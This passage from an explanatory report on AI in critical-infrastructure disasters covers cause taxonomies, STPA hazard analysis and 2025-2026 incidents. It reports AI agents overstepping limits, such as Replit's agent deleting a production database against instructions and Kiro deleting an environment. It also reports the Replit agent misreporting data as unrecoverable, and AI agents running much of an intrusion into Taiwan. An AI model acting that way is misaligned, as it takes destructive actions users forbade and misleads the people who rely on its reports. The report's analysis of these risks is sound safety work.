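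They also conclude from the chart that "loss of control" should not cover events below the threshold, because no concrete scenario falls there. This is weak evidence, because people who write about the dangers of advanced AI have little reason to imagine minor accidents. Their choice of scenarios reflects what worries them more than what counts as losing control. The review does establish that "loss of control" usually refers to something short of extinction, since two-thirds of the concrete scenarios are Bounded.

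### Four causes

The cause of a disaster can't be inferred from how much damage it does or how hard it is to stop. AI can be involved in an infrastructure disaster in four main ways.

Erroneous execution occurs when an AI system takes a harmful action, or fails to act, though nobody intended harm. People can also use AI to attack infrastructure, or attack an AI that helps run it, for instance by feeding it false data. Finally, an AI agent can take an unsanctioned action, meaning one that its developer, operator or user has not authorised.

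An AI system can have access to a control without having the authority to use it. Stix and colleagues distinguish between a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities available to it, and its permissions, which are what people have authorised it to do with them. An agent told only to read a pump schedule, but given a password that also lets it change the schedule, has the affordance to change it but not the permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses a similar idea when it defines loss of control as a model diverging so far from "authorized constraints" that a human operator can no longer prevent undesired outcomes.

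DHS uses three categories instead of four. According to SecurityWeek, the department's 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure cover attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that DHS repeated these categories in a framework later that year.

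| Cause | Example at a waterworks | DHS category |
|---|---|---|
| Error without intent | The AI misreads a sensor and overfills a tank | Failures in design and implementation |
| People attacking with AI | Intruders use AI to help them break into the control system | Attacks using AI |
| People attacking an AI | Somebody feeds false data to the AI that forecasts demand | Attacks targeting AI systems |
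| An AI acting without authority | An agent changes a pump schedule that it may only read | Unclear; probably failures in design and implementation |

DHS's scheme does not make clear where the last row belongs. No person is attacking anything, so the only category left is design and implementation, and there is some support for putting it there. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), a report from the US Congress's auditor, quotes the guidance behind the scheme, which lists "unintended behavior" under that heading along with malfunctions. Security Intelligence reports that DHS lists "autonomy" as a common failure of this kind. But the category then includes both an AI that misreads a gauge and an agent that works around its operators. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*, a law firm's summary, illustrates it mostly with ordinary engineering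 faults such as inconsistent maintenance and statistical bias.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental loss of control, which results from things like overdependence or AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally works against human control. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidental cases because breaking the connection stops the problem. An adversarial system may adapt to what is done to stop it, so responders need a planned series of stronger measures. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", and argue that malfunctions would still happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

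The four causes can overlap. The Safety Report describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database and an AI agent that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The user never authorised the action, but it makes more sense to call this an attack on the AI because a person deliberately caused it. The database deletion is harder to classify. It was an error because nobody intended harm, but it was also unsanctioned because the user had forbidden any changes. To choose between the two labels, investigators would have to find out whether the agent lost track of the instruction or went ahead despite it.

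Categories also do not indicate how large each risk is. GAO examined 17 AI risk assessments that US agencies had prepared for infrastructure sectors by January 2024, after DHS circulated the three categories. None measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. Agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short, and GAO also blamed gaps in DHS's initial guidance.

### When AI is the cause

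Some form of AI will soon be present at most infrastructure accidents, but that doesn't make it the cause. A reasonable test is whether the harm would have happened at the same scale without the AI. The Safety Report uses the same kind of comparison when it describes marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "net new" is similar.

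As a sum, the test is:

harm due to AI = harm that happened − harm that would have happened without the AI

Suppose attackers cut off power to 200,000 homes with an AI's help, but could have cut off only 10,000 without it. The AI accounts for 190,000 of those homes, although the attackers are to blame for all of them. If they had used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in an email, it would have added no homes to the total, and the blackout would not be an AI disaster.

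It is hard to decide what "without the AI" means. For a plant that AI controls, the fairest comparison is with whatever the owner would otherwise have used, such as a conventional controller or a person turning valves by hand. If a sensor froze and a competent operator would have made the same mistake as the AI, the sensor caused the accident. The answer could change if the AI made the same mistake at fifty waterworks in one morning. Fifty operators would be unlikely to do that, so the AI would be responsible for the scale even if each error was ordinary. The Safety Report says that AI agents built on the same model may fail in correlated ways, but that there is still little evidence of this from systems in use.

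An accident can have several causes that pass the test. If an AI overfills a tank and the separate safety valve sticks, the flood required both failures, so both are causes. The test gives no way to divide the blame between them. It also gives the wrong result when two causes are each sufficient. If an AI error and a lightning strike would each have blacked out a city in the same minute, the city would still have gone dark without either one, so neither passes the test, even though each was sufficient. Investigators then have to ask whether the AI's error would have been enough by itself.

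AI can cause individual accidents and still make infrastructure safer overall. Suppose a country's waterworks had ten floods a year under human operators and have four under AI, all four caused by mistakes that a person would not have made. The AI then causes four floods a year but reduces the total by six. An investigator looking at one of those floods needs to know that the AI caused it, while a regulator deciding whether to allow the AI needs to know how the total changed.

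Companies that sign the EU Code must report within two days if a model "has led to" a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP. Few investigators could establish in that time what would have happened without the model. A reasonable suspicion that AI made the difference should therefore be enough for an early report, and investigators can apply the full test later.

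## Erroneous execution: harm that nobody intended

An AI system can cause an accident by giving equipment a wrong command or failing to give a necessary one, even if nobody attacks the system and it remains under human control. Such errors have already erased a company's database, interrupted a cloud service and taken driverless cars into a closed section of freeway, but none came close to a catastrophe. As of early December 2026, no utility, aviation or telecoms outage that year appears to have been traced to AI, although several commentators blamed AI for a run of US outages in November.

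### Four kinds of unsafe command

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for listing a controller's possible errors before they happen. In STPA, a system is safe as long as its controllers keep it within certain limits. An accident means that control has failed somewhere, even if no part has broken.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as a town going without water, and the states that could lead to them, such as an empty tank. Next, they map who or what sends commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson's method lists four possibilities: a needed action is not taken, a harmful one is taken, an action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or an action lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analysts work out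 why the controller might make each error.

In the water tank example, suppose that an AI moves the inlet valve. The tank has a floor of ten square metres, and a separate safety system closes a second valve at 2.8 metres. At night, the open inlet brings in ten litres a second more than customers use, so the level rises one millimetre a second. From 6:00 to 6:40 in the morning, customers use ten litres a second more than the inlet can supply. The tank has to provide the missing 24,000 litres, so the level must be at 2.4 metres by 6:00. The level is 2.0 metres before the refill.

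| Unsafe control action | What the AI does | Result | What the safety system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed action is not taken | Never starts the refill | The tank runs dry at about 6:33 | Nothing |
| A harmful action is taken | Opens the valve while a crew is cleaning the empty tank | The crew is in half a metre of water within about eight minutes | Nothing until 2.8 metres |
| Wrong time or order | Starts the refill at 6:00 instead of 5:45 | Customers use all the incoming water, and the tank runs dry at about 6:33 | Nothing |
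| Lasts too long | Leaves the valve open for 15 minutes instead of seven | The level heads for 2.9 metres | Closes the second valve after about 13 minutes |
| Stops too soon | Closes the valve at 2.2 metres | The tank runs dry at about 6:37 | Nothing |

The safety system prevents only overflow because that is all it was designed to do. Its designers could add a switch that stops the outlet pumps when the water level gets too low. This would protect the pumps but cut off the town's water, which is the loss the analysts wanted to avoid. Many kinds of infrastructure have this problem because turning them off is itself harmful. The ENEOS Materials staff who trusted their plant's safety instrumentation had better reason to do so, since a rubber plant can shut down without depriving a town of an essential service.

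*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) argues that STPA suits AI better than older hazard analysis methods. The older methods work well when engineers can trace an accident to a broken part, and when the system behaves predictably and has explicit, stable objectives. An AI may meet none of these conditions. It can also operate exactly as trained and still put the system in a dangerous state.

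The framework covers a simple control system in everyday operation, but it does not yet fully address systems with several AI agents or systems in which a person and an AI share control. That is a significant gap for infrastructure, where most AI advises a person who makes the final decision. STPA also lists possible errors but not their probabilities, so a water company can use it to decide what to test but not to estimate how often a tank will run dry.

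### Why an AI gives the wrong command

Barrett and colleagues look for causes of error in each part of the control loop: the controller's algorithm, its model of the process, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays in between. Some errors, such as those from a frozen sensor, could happen to any controller, while others are specific to systems that learn from data or generate text.

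One such cause is a badly specified objective. Suppose the tank's AI learns to maximise this score:

score = −(pumping cost) − $1,000 × (number of water shortages)

Suppose an AI controls a town's water tank and is penalized $1,000 for each shortage. Keeping the tank low saves $40 a day in pumping but causes a shortage one day in 50. The expected penalty is $20 a day, so the AI scores $20 a day better by keeping the tank low. If a shortage really costs the town $10,000, the expected cost is $200 a day, and the town loses $160 a day overall. The algorithm works as designed, but the engineers set the penalty too low, and nobody may notice until the first shortage.

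Conditions unlike the training data are a second common cause. An AI trained on three years of normal operation may have no example of a burst main or a citywide evacuation. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that systems facing new conditions may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. It attributes the most serious weaknesses of AI in infrastructure less to malfunction than to designs that fail to anticipate surprises. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often such failures happen. A PID controller can also perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, but it does so more predictably.

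Conditions can also move gradually away from those in the training data, which engineers call model drift. If the extra water that the town needs at the morning peak grows by 5% a year, it will rise from 24,000 litres to 26,460 in two years. An AI that still fills the tank to 2.4 metres will leave it dry for the last four minutes of the peak. No component has failed, and the daily change is too small to stand out. Rob Demain, who runs the security company e2e-assure, warned in CybersecAsia that drift could lead to unsafe decisions if AI recommendations override established manual checks.

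Stale data can do as much damage as false data. If readings reach the AI five minutes late, the level has risen another 30 centimetres by the time each arrives. An AI that stops the refill when the reading is 2.4 metres will stop it when the true level is 2.7 metres. An AI that also receives data from flow meters might notice the discrepancy, but only if its developers trained or programmed it to check.

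Language models can also invent facts. If an operator asks one for the tank's maximum safe level, it might give a plausible figure that appears in no manual. This is mostly a danger for AI that advises people, and the defence is to check the manual. If an agent can act on its own advice, that check may not happen.

Finally, an agent can exceed its instructions while trying to complete a task. For example, an agent told to report errors in a pump schedule might correct one itself.

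### Three incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the production database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had instructed the agent to change nothing. The agent also reported, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

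The damage was small, but the false report afterwards is worrying for infrastructure. An operator who believed such a report during an emergency might spend hours rebuilding something that a backup could have restored in minutes.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a customer-facing service was down for 13 hours.

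Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking spending, in one region in mainland China.

Amazon's explanation doesn't rule out the AI as a cause. The excessive permissions allowed the agent to delete the environment but didn't make it do so. If a competent engineer with the same permissions would have made a smaller change, both the permissions and the agent's choice were necessary for the outage. Amazon's point about the scale is stronger, since losing a spending tool in one region is much less serious than losing the cloud services that hospitals and banks depend on.

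Waymo's driverless cars provide the clearest physical example. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided, and it suspended driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It had already suspended them once that year. A temporary closure could confuse a system trained mostly on normal roads, but the cars' behaviour alone does not establish that this was the reason.

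Waymo's cars kept running on city streets. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That figure covers all of Waymo's driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeways.

### What caused the November 2026 outages

Far larger disruptions followed within days. Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 12, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States on November 13. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on November 16. Many people suspected AI, partly because the FAA had announced the national rollout of an AI flight-routing tool three days before the ground stop.

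Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, pointed out the timing in *What could possibly go wrong?* (2026). In a second post, *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* (2026), he argued that AI appeared to be partly responsible for the outages. He gave three reasons: inexperienced people are using AI to write code they don't understand, AI agents with unrestricted internet access can do considerable harm, and criminals and hostile states can exploit AI. He admitted that nobody knew how much was malice and how much was incompetence.

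Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed the outages on executives who cut staff and relied on language models to write code. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested on November 16 that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing to them.

The most detailed findings came later, when FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on December 1 that technicians had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. When they returned on November 13, the router still would not configure properly because of a flaw in a fibre-optic line, but a technician forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the FAA's network, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

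The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, gave a slightly different explanation, which puts more of the blame on the equipment and less on the technician than Bedford's does. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reported that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made worse. Neither explanation involves AI. In STPA's terms, a person took a harmful action after getting feedback that something was wrong.

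A single device caused severe disruption. Radar and communications became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and flights did not resume until 8:15. Airlines cancelled more than 9,000 flights that day and delayed nearly 25,000, according to NPR's *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (2026). It was the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001. Grounding the planes was a precaution, so the public lost time and money to avoid something worse.

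SMART, the AI system that people suspected, could not have sent those messages if officials have described its role correctly. Staff in an office near Washington use it to analyse weather, schedules and other data, and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre. The command centre passes them to air traffic controllers, who decide what to do. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that government officials and the developer, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection with the ground stop.

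Those denials came within days from people with an interest in the $875 million system, so they were weak evidence on their own. The later router explanation is much stronger because it specifies the device, the place and the sequence of events, but it does not establish whether SMART is safe. House Democrats had asked for an audit in October, before the ground stop, because they worried that the system might invent safety-critical information or interfere with controllers' decisions.

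Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the company's outage to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that route traffic to its email service. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft had moved Teams traffic onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The company says the servers could normally have handled all three at once, but with the defect they stopped responding. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, adds that the defect was a "lock contention", which occurs when parts of a program hold one another up while waiting to use the same resource.

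*Microsoft apologises for 24-hour global outage, blames tech glitch* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI agents. This does not quite answer critics like Allen, who complain about AI-written code, because Microsoft's statement could be true even if a language model wrote the faulty line months earlier. But nobody has produced evidence that one did, and programmers were writing bugs of this type long before language models existed.

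The other explanations are much less detailed. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Chase blamed an internal software bug and United blamed a technology problem. Those descriptions don't rule out AI-written code, but they would fit almost any computer failure.

There was also probably no unusual wave of outages to explain. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to November 16, the most in a year. Yet there had been only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. The failures were more noticeable because they hit widely used services. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that they were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades, and that they had nothing to do with using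 AI to write or ship code.

A more plausible theory is that AI contributed indirectly. AI models can now find security flaws very quickly, so organisations are hurrying to update old software, and each change could cause a failure. Kitson (2026) blames these hurried updates in *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, complained to Walker that organisations are cutting out cross-checks and stress tests.

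This applies to an outage only if the change behind it would not have happened without AI. The change behind the ground stop probably would have happened anyway. The router was part of L3Harris's planned move from copper to fibre, which was already more than 70% complete, and the FAA had good reasons to replace ageing equipment. Microsoft describes its maintenance as planned, and nothing published links it to a rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

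Marcus published both posts before Microsoft's November 20 report and the FAA's testimony. His suspicion was reasonable to raise, but the two best-documented outages do not support it. Agents with internet access are a real danger, as he warned, but they played no known part in either outage.

### Experiments with simulated grids and plants

Real incidents are a poor way to measure error rates because companies seldom publish how many decisions their AI systems got right. Experiments can count both correct and incorrect decisions. Two experiments from 2025 show how far language models and reinforcement learning had progressed, and how little a good result can prove.

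Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London tested language models on recovery from faults in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025). They randomly generated 180 simplified plants, each a map of 4 to 25 operating states, such as "heating" or "draining", and the moves allowed between them. A model had to plan a route back to normal operation. A separate program checked the plan, and the model had to try again if the plan contained a forbidden move. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini found a valid route in every case within five retries.

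The models achieved the perfect score with the checker's help. If a model got 30% of its plans wrong and its attempts were independent, it would fail six times in a row only about 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶), so it would have a good chance of getting through all 180 plants without a final failure. A real plant rarely has a checker that knows every safe and unsafe move, and it may not have time for six attempts.

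The test also had too few trials to rule out occasional failures. If a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 180 trials, that limit is 1.7%, so a plant that needed one recovery plan a day could still have about six failures a year. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably need fewer retries, but it would take about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that they fail less than once in ten thousand plans.

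In the second part of the experiment, a language model controlled two heaters, on a small laboratory device and in a simulation of it, to hold the average temperature steady despite disturbances. It performed about as well as a conventional PID controller. Its failures included lapses in following instructions and crude approximations of the equations that govern heating. The result is an achievement for a model that generates text, but a plant owner has little reason to switch, since PID is cheaper and far easier to predict.

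Power grids are a harder test because one decision can overload equipment elsewhere. *RL2Grid* (2025), by Enrico Marchesini, Benjamin Donnot, Constance Crozier and colleagues, provides standard tasks for reinforcement learning, built on simulation software from the French grid operator RTE. An algorithm has to keep a simulated grid running through actions such as switching connections or changing generators' output. Grid operators helped design the benchmark, which includes their rules of thumb and limits based on human expertise.

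After testing well-known learning algorithms on these tasks, the team concluded that real grids would need new methods. Reinforcement learning successfully runs one distillation column at ENEOS Materials, but this is weak evidence about a national grid. The column has two valves and a stable purpose, while a grid has many interacting controls and can fail within seconds.

### Will misconfigured AI shut down a G20 country's infrastructure?

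In a February 2026 press release reported by CybersecAsia, the consultancy Gartner forecast that misconfigured AI will bring down critical infrastructure across a G20 country by 2028. The forecast concerns cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. According to the accompanying commentary, the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a flawed update or a misplaced decimal point.

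CybersecAsia's article criticises the forecast, which was issued in a press release, for having no published method. Companies that sell security products can easily repeat such an alarming prediction in their marketing. The article also argues that past disruptions have rarely come from AI errors alone. It cites the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, where operators stopped the flow of fuel as a precaution after criminals attacked the company's office computers.

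Another criticism is that the forecast focuses on the wrong problem. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, points instead to the accounts that automated systems use to log in to one another. If such an account has too many privileges, a single mistake can spread across many systems. Guccione's company sells software for managing accounts and passwords, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the Kiro incident fits it well. His criticism also overlaps with the forecast, because giving an AI system too many privileges is one way of misconfiguring it.

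Some arithmetic gives an idea of what the forecast would require. The G20 includes 19 individual countries, which gives about 38 country-years between the forecast and the start of 2028. If *p* is the chance of such a shutdown in one country in one year, and is the same everywhere, then:

P(at least one shutdown) = 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁸

For even odds, *p* must be about 1.8%, or one shutdown per country every 55 years. Gartner's "will" suggests a probability nearer 90%, which requires a *p* of about 5.9%, or one shutdown per country every 17 years.

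Whether those rates are absurd depends on what counts as shutting down national infrastructure. The United States has had three nationwide ground stops for any reason in 25 years, a rate of 12% a year in one sector. If ground stops count, and other G20 countries have some kind of national shutdown equally often, AI misconfiguration would have to cause about one in seven of these shutdowns for the forecast to have even odds of coming true. Blackouts of a whole country are much rarer, so if only those count, AI would have to cause a far larger share.

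The November ground stop supports part of Gartner's argument. A technician misconfigured one device, and air travel stopped across a G20 country for nearly five hours. If the device had used AI, the forecast might already have come true, even if the AI had played no part in the failure. Gartner describes a credible way for a national system to fail, but it gives no method and doesn't define "shut down", so there is little reason to trust the date.

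## Deliberate attacks on physical processes by people using AI

Hackers disrupted the water systems of several US towns in July 2026, and a month later US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written code to prepare attacks on industrial controllers. No publicly known attack that clearly involved AI has yet done serious physical damage, but AI models are improving quickly in tests of this kind of attack. The main disagreement is over how much harm attackers' lack of expertise was preventing.

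### What counts as a process-control attack

A process-control attack is a deliberate attempt to disrupt or damage a physical process through the systems that control it. Intruders in a waterworks' computers carry out such an attack if they change the set point for a tank's water level or hide the true level from the operator. If they only copy customers' bank details, that is data theft, and the water keeps flowing. Locking the billing computers and demanding money is a ransomware attack, which stops the water only if managers decide that they can't operate without those computers.

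Attacks that disrupt physical processes indirectly, through ordinary computers, can still be very expensive. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021 began with an attack on office computers. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which looked like ransomware, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and halted ports and factories by wiping their ordinary computers. A White House assessment put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, far more than any known process-control attack has cost.

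Ransomware normally leaves pumps and turbines intact, and staff can restart them once they trust the computers again. An attack on process controls can break equipment that takes months to replace, or injure people nearby. Data theft can also be the first stage of such an attack, because stolen passwords and plant documents help intruders carry it out. When intruders are found in an energy company's network, outsiders often can't tell whether they came to spy or to prepare for sabotage.

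### The record before AI

Four attacks from before the current generation of AI dominate discussion of the subject.

| Attack | Physical effect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Destroyed perhaps 1,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges | Months |
| Ukrainian blackout, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | One to six hours |
| Ukrainian blackout, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour |
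| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Emergency shutdowns, with no reported injuries | No official figure |

Stuxnet is the only one of the four known to have destroyed much equipment. It was a worm designed to spin Iranian centrifuges out of control, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has claimed it, according to NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026). The Ukrainian blackouts were short because crews could drive to the substations and restore power by hand. A utility can do this only if its equipment still has manual controls and its staff still know how to use them.

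The Saudi case came closest to causing many deaths. The attackers got into the plant's most sensitive equipment, the safety system that prevents explosions and releases of toxic gas. Investigators believe that even this well-resourced team made a mistake and that the system responded by shutting the plant down, which is how the owner discovered them. The United States later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute over the attack.

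### Why physical damage has been rare

Taiwan's government counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). NPR reports that the security company Dragos has identified only ten types of malware aimed at industrial control systems since 2010. The gap is enormous, although the two figures measure different things and Taiwan's count presumably includes many trivial probes.

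One explanation is that attackers didn't know enough about the systems. Two waterworks may use different equipment, and an intruder who can read a company's email may not know which of a thousand settings matter. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that this obscurity used to provide much of the protection for industrial systems. The Chinese technology news site CBINEWS reported his remark in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026).

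Engineering provides another. If an attacker raised the target level of the tank in the earlier examples, the separate safety system would still close the second valve at 2.8 metres, so the attacker would have to defeat that system too to cause a flood. If three barriers each failed independently 10% of the time, all three would fail together only once in a thousand times. That figure overstates the protection against a deliberate attack, because an attacker can go after the barriers one by one, as the intruders at the Saudi plant tried to do.

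Most attackers may also not want to cause this kind of damage. Criminals can make money from ransomware without causing physical damage. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), said in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already had access to US infrastructure systems, which suggests that something other than lack of access is holding them back. But the experts in the same discussion tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, and deterrence does little to prevent accidents.

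AI's effect depends on which of these explanations matters most. AI can supply knowledge and may help an attacker understand a safety system, but it does little to change a government's reasons for avoiding war.

### The July attacks on water systems

In April, months before the water attacks, EPA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), written with the FBI, the NSA and CISA, warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were disrupting industrial controllers in several infrastructure sectors.

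In July, hackers locked operators out of water systems, particularly in Minnesota. Some towns, including Braham, switched to a backup supply or told residents to boil their water while they looked for the cause. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attacks affected water pressure in some places. By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions. NPR now puts the number of affected US water treatment facilities in the hundreds, but found no evidence that the attacks made the water dangerous. The federal government has not publicly blamed anyone, though most experts think Iran is the most likely culprit.

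Soon after the first wave, hackers began a second, in which they changed the settings of industrial equipment instead of locking people out. These changes were harder to notice than a lockout, because an operator had to remember the old settings. Dragos discovered the second wave only after November, when an online persona called the American Reckoning published material about the attacks. Together, the two waves reached thousands of devices in more than two dozen countries, including some in oil, gas and manufacturing. The months of delay are more troubling than the damage, because an attacker who understood the equipment better could have used that time to do more harm.

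Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that these attackers tried to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits "with little understanding of the processes behind them".

AI's role in the attacks is uncertain. On August 17, CBINEWS reported that there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks, referring to the first wave. Dragos judged that the second wave's malware was probably written with AI's help, according to Monitum OT's *Dragos says Iran-linked water utility malware was simple and likely AI-written* (2026). This brief summary of another outlet's report doesn't explain the judgement. Its headline also links the malware to Iran, but Dragos told NPR that it had not tied the group to any country.

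Even if Dragos is right about the AI, the malware was simple enough that a reasonably good programmer could probably have written it. In that case AI may have saved the attackers a few weeks of work without making the attack any worse. It would have made a much larger difference if nobody in the group could program.

### The UK power plant

The Telegraph reported in August that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a British power plant, leading to a four-day shutdown. Sabin, who relayed the story for Axios, noted that the attack did not affect the country's wider power supply. The shutdown lasted far longer than either Ukrainian blackout, but a national grid can draw power from other plants.

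As of late August, nobody had said publicly what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached. It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant or its operators shut it down as a precaution. If the operators did, the incident resembles the Colonial Pipeline shutdown more than the Ukrainian blackouts. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks said he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents.

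Later research makes an Iranian role more plausible. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) reports findings by Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, that the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months building tools for tampering with industrial controllers. The group's targets included US water utilities and the UK energy sector, but the findings don't show that it attacked this particular plant. Geller's *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (2026) reports that the threat has continued since then and describes a prolific attacker with expanded capabilities.

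There is no public evidence that AI contributed to the shutdown. Journalists have tended to discuss the shutdown alongside AI because it became public in the same week as a US warning about AI-written attack code.

### The official warning about AI-written code

The NSA and other US agencies warned on August 19 that hackers were using AI-generated code in "targeted reconnaissance and capability development" against controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). The targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

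Of the 2026 cases involving industrial controllers, this one has the best evidence of AI use, because several agencies stated it outright, but the least physical effect. The agencies thought that the hackers were studying their targets and preparing "to cause operational effects" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They did not attribute the activity to anyone. Sabin reports that the AI-written code targeted a type of device that played a key role in the water attacks, but this overlap doesn't prove that anyone used the code in July.

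Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist, told Greig that the activity was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half is easy by comparison. The Saudi attack gives reason to doubt this, because the intruders there completed the first half and still failed at the second. Proctor is also chief executive of Frenos, which tests industrial systems for weaknesses, so he stands to gain if people see the threat as urgent.

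### AI agents at Taiwan's energy companies

The clearest example of AI carrying out most of an intrusion is a July campaign against Taiwan. Dream, an Israeli security company, recovered an archive of 1,395 files from the operation. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight AI agents worked at once and launched 12 waves of attacks over about four days. They compromised 85 government accounts, took more than 2,500 personnel records, and moved on to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream did not name the victim, but Taiwan's government confirmed that its agencies were attacked that month with the help of AI agents.

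Sources disagree about how much people directed the agents. CNN's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Kenny Huang, the head of Taiwan's internet registry, called the incident the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry described a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator must at least have chosen the target and set the objective. These accounts can be reconciled if a person picked the victim and then left the agents to decide each step, which Dream's files suggest is roughly what happened.

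It is less clear what the agents did at the energy companies. Lagonsin writes that they "moved into" the companies and the nuclear agency, while the Reuters story on AsiaOne reports only that they scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses. None of these accounts mentions a physical effect or access to industrial controls. On the evidence so far, this was data theft that reached the energy sector, and AI carried out much of it.

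### How well AI models do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, including Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, could not complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck on the office-IT part of the range, so the result provides little evidence about how it would handle industrial equipment.

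In May a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time that any model had done so. It also completed the other range, a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier version. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for that one. The results appear in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

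Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The change from failure to three successes is also weak evidence by itself. If the earlier version also had ten attempts and the two versions were equally good, all three successes would come from the newer one by luck about 10% of the time. The better result on the second range makes luck a less likely explanation.

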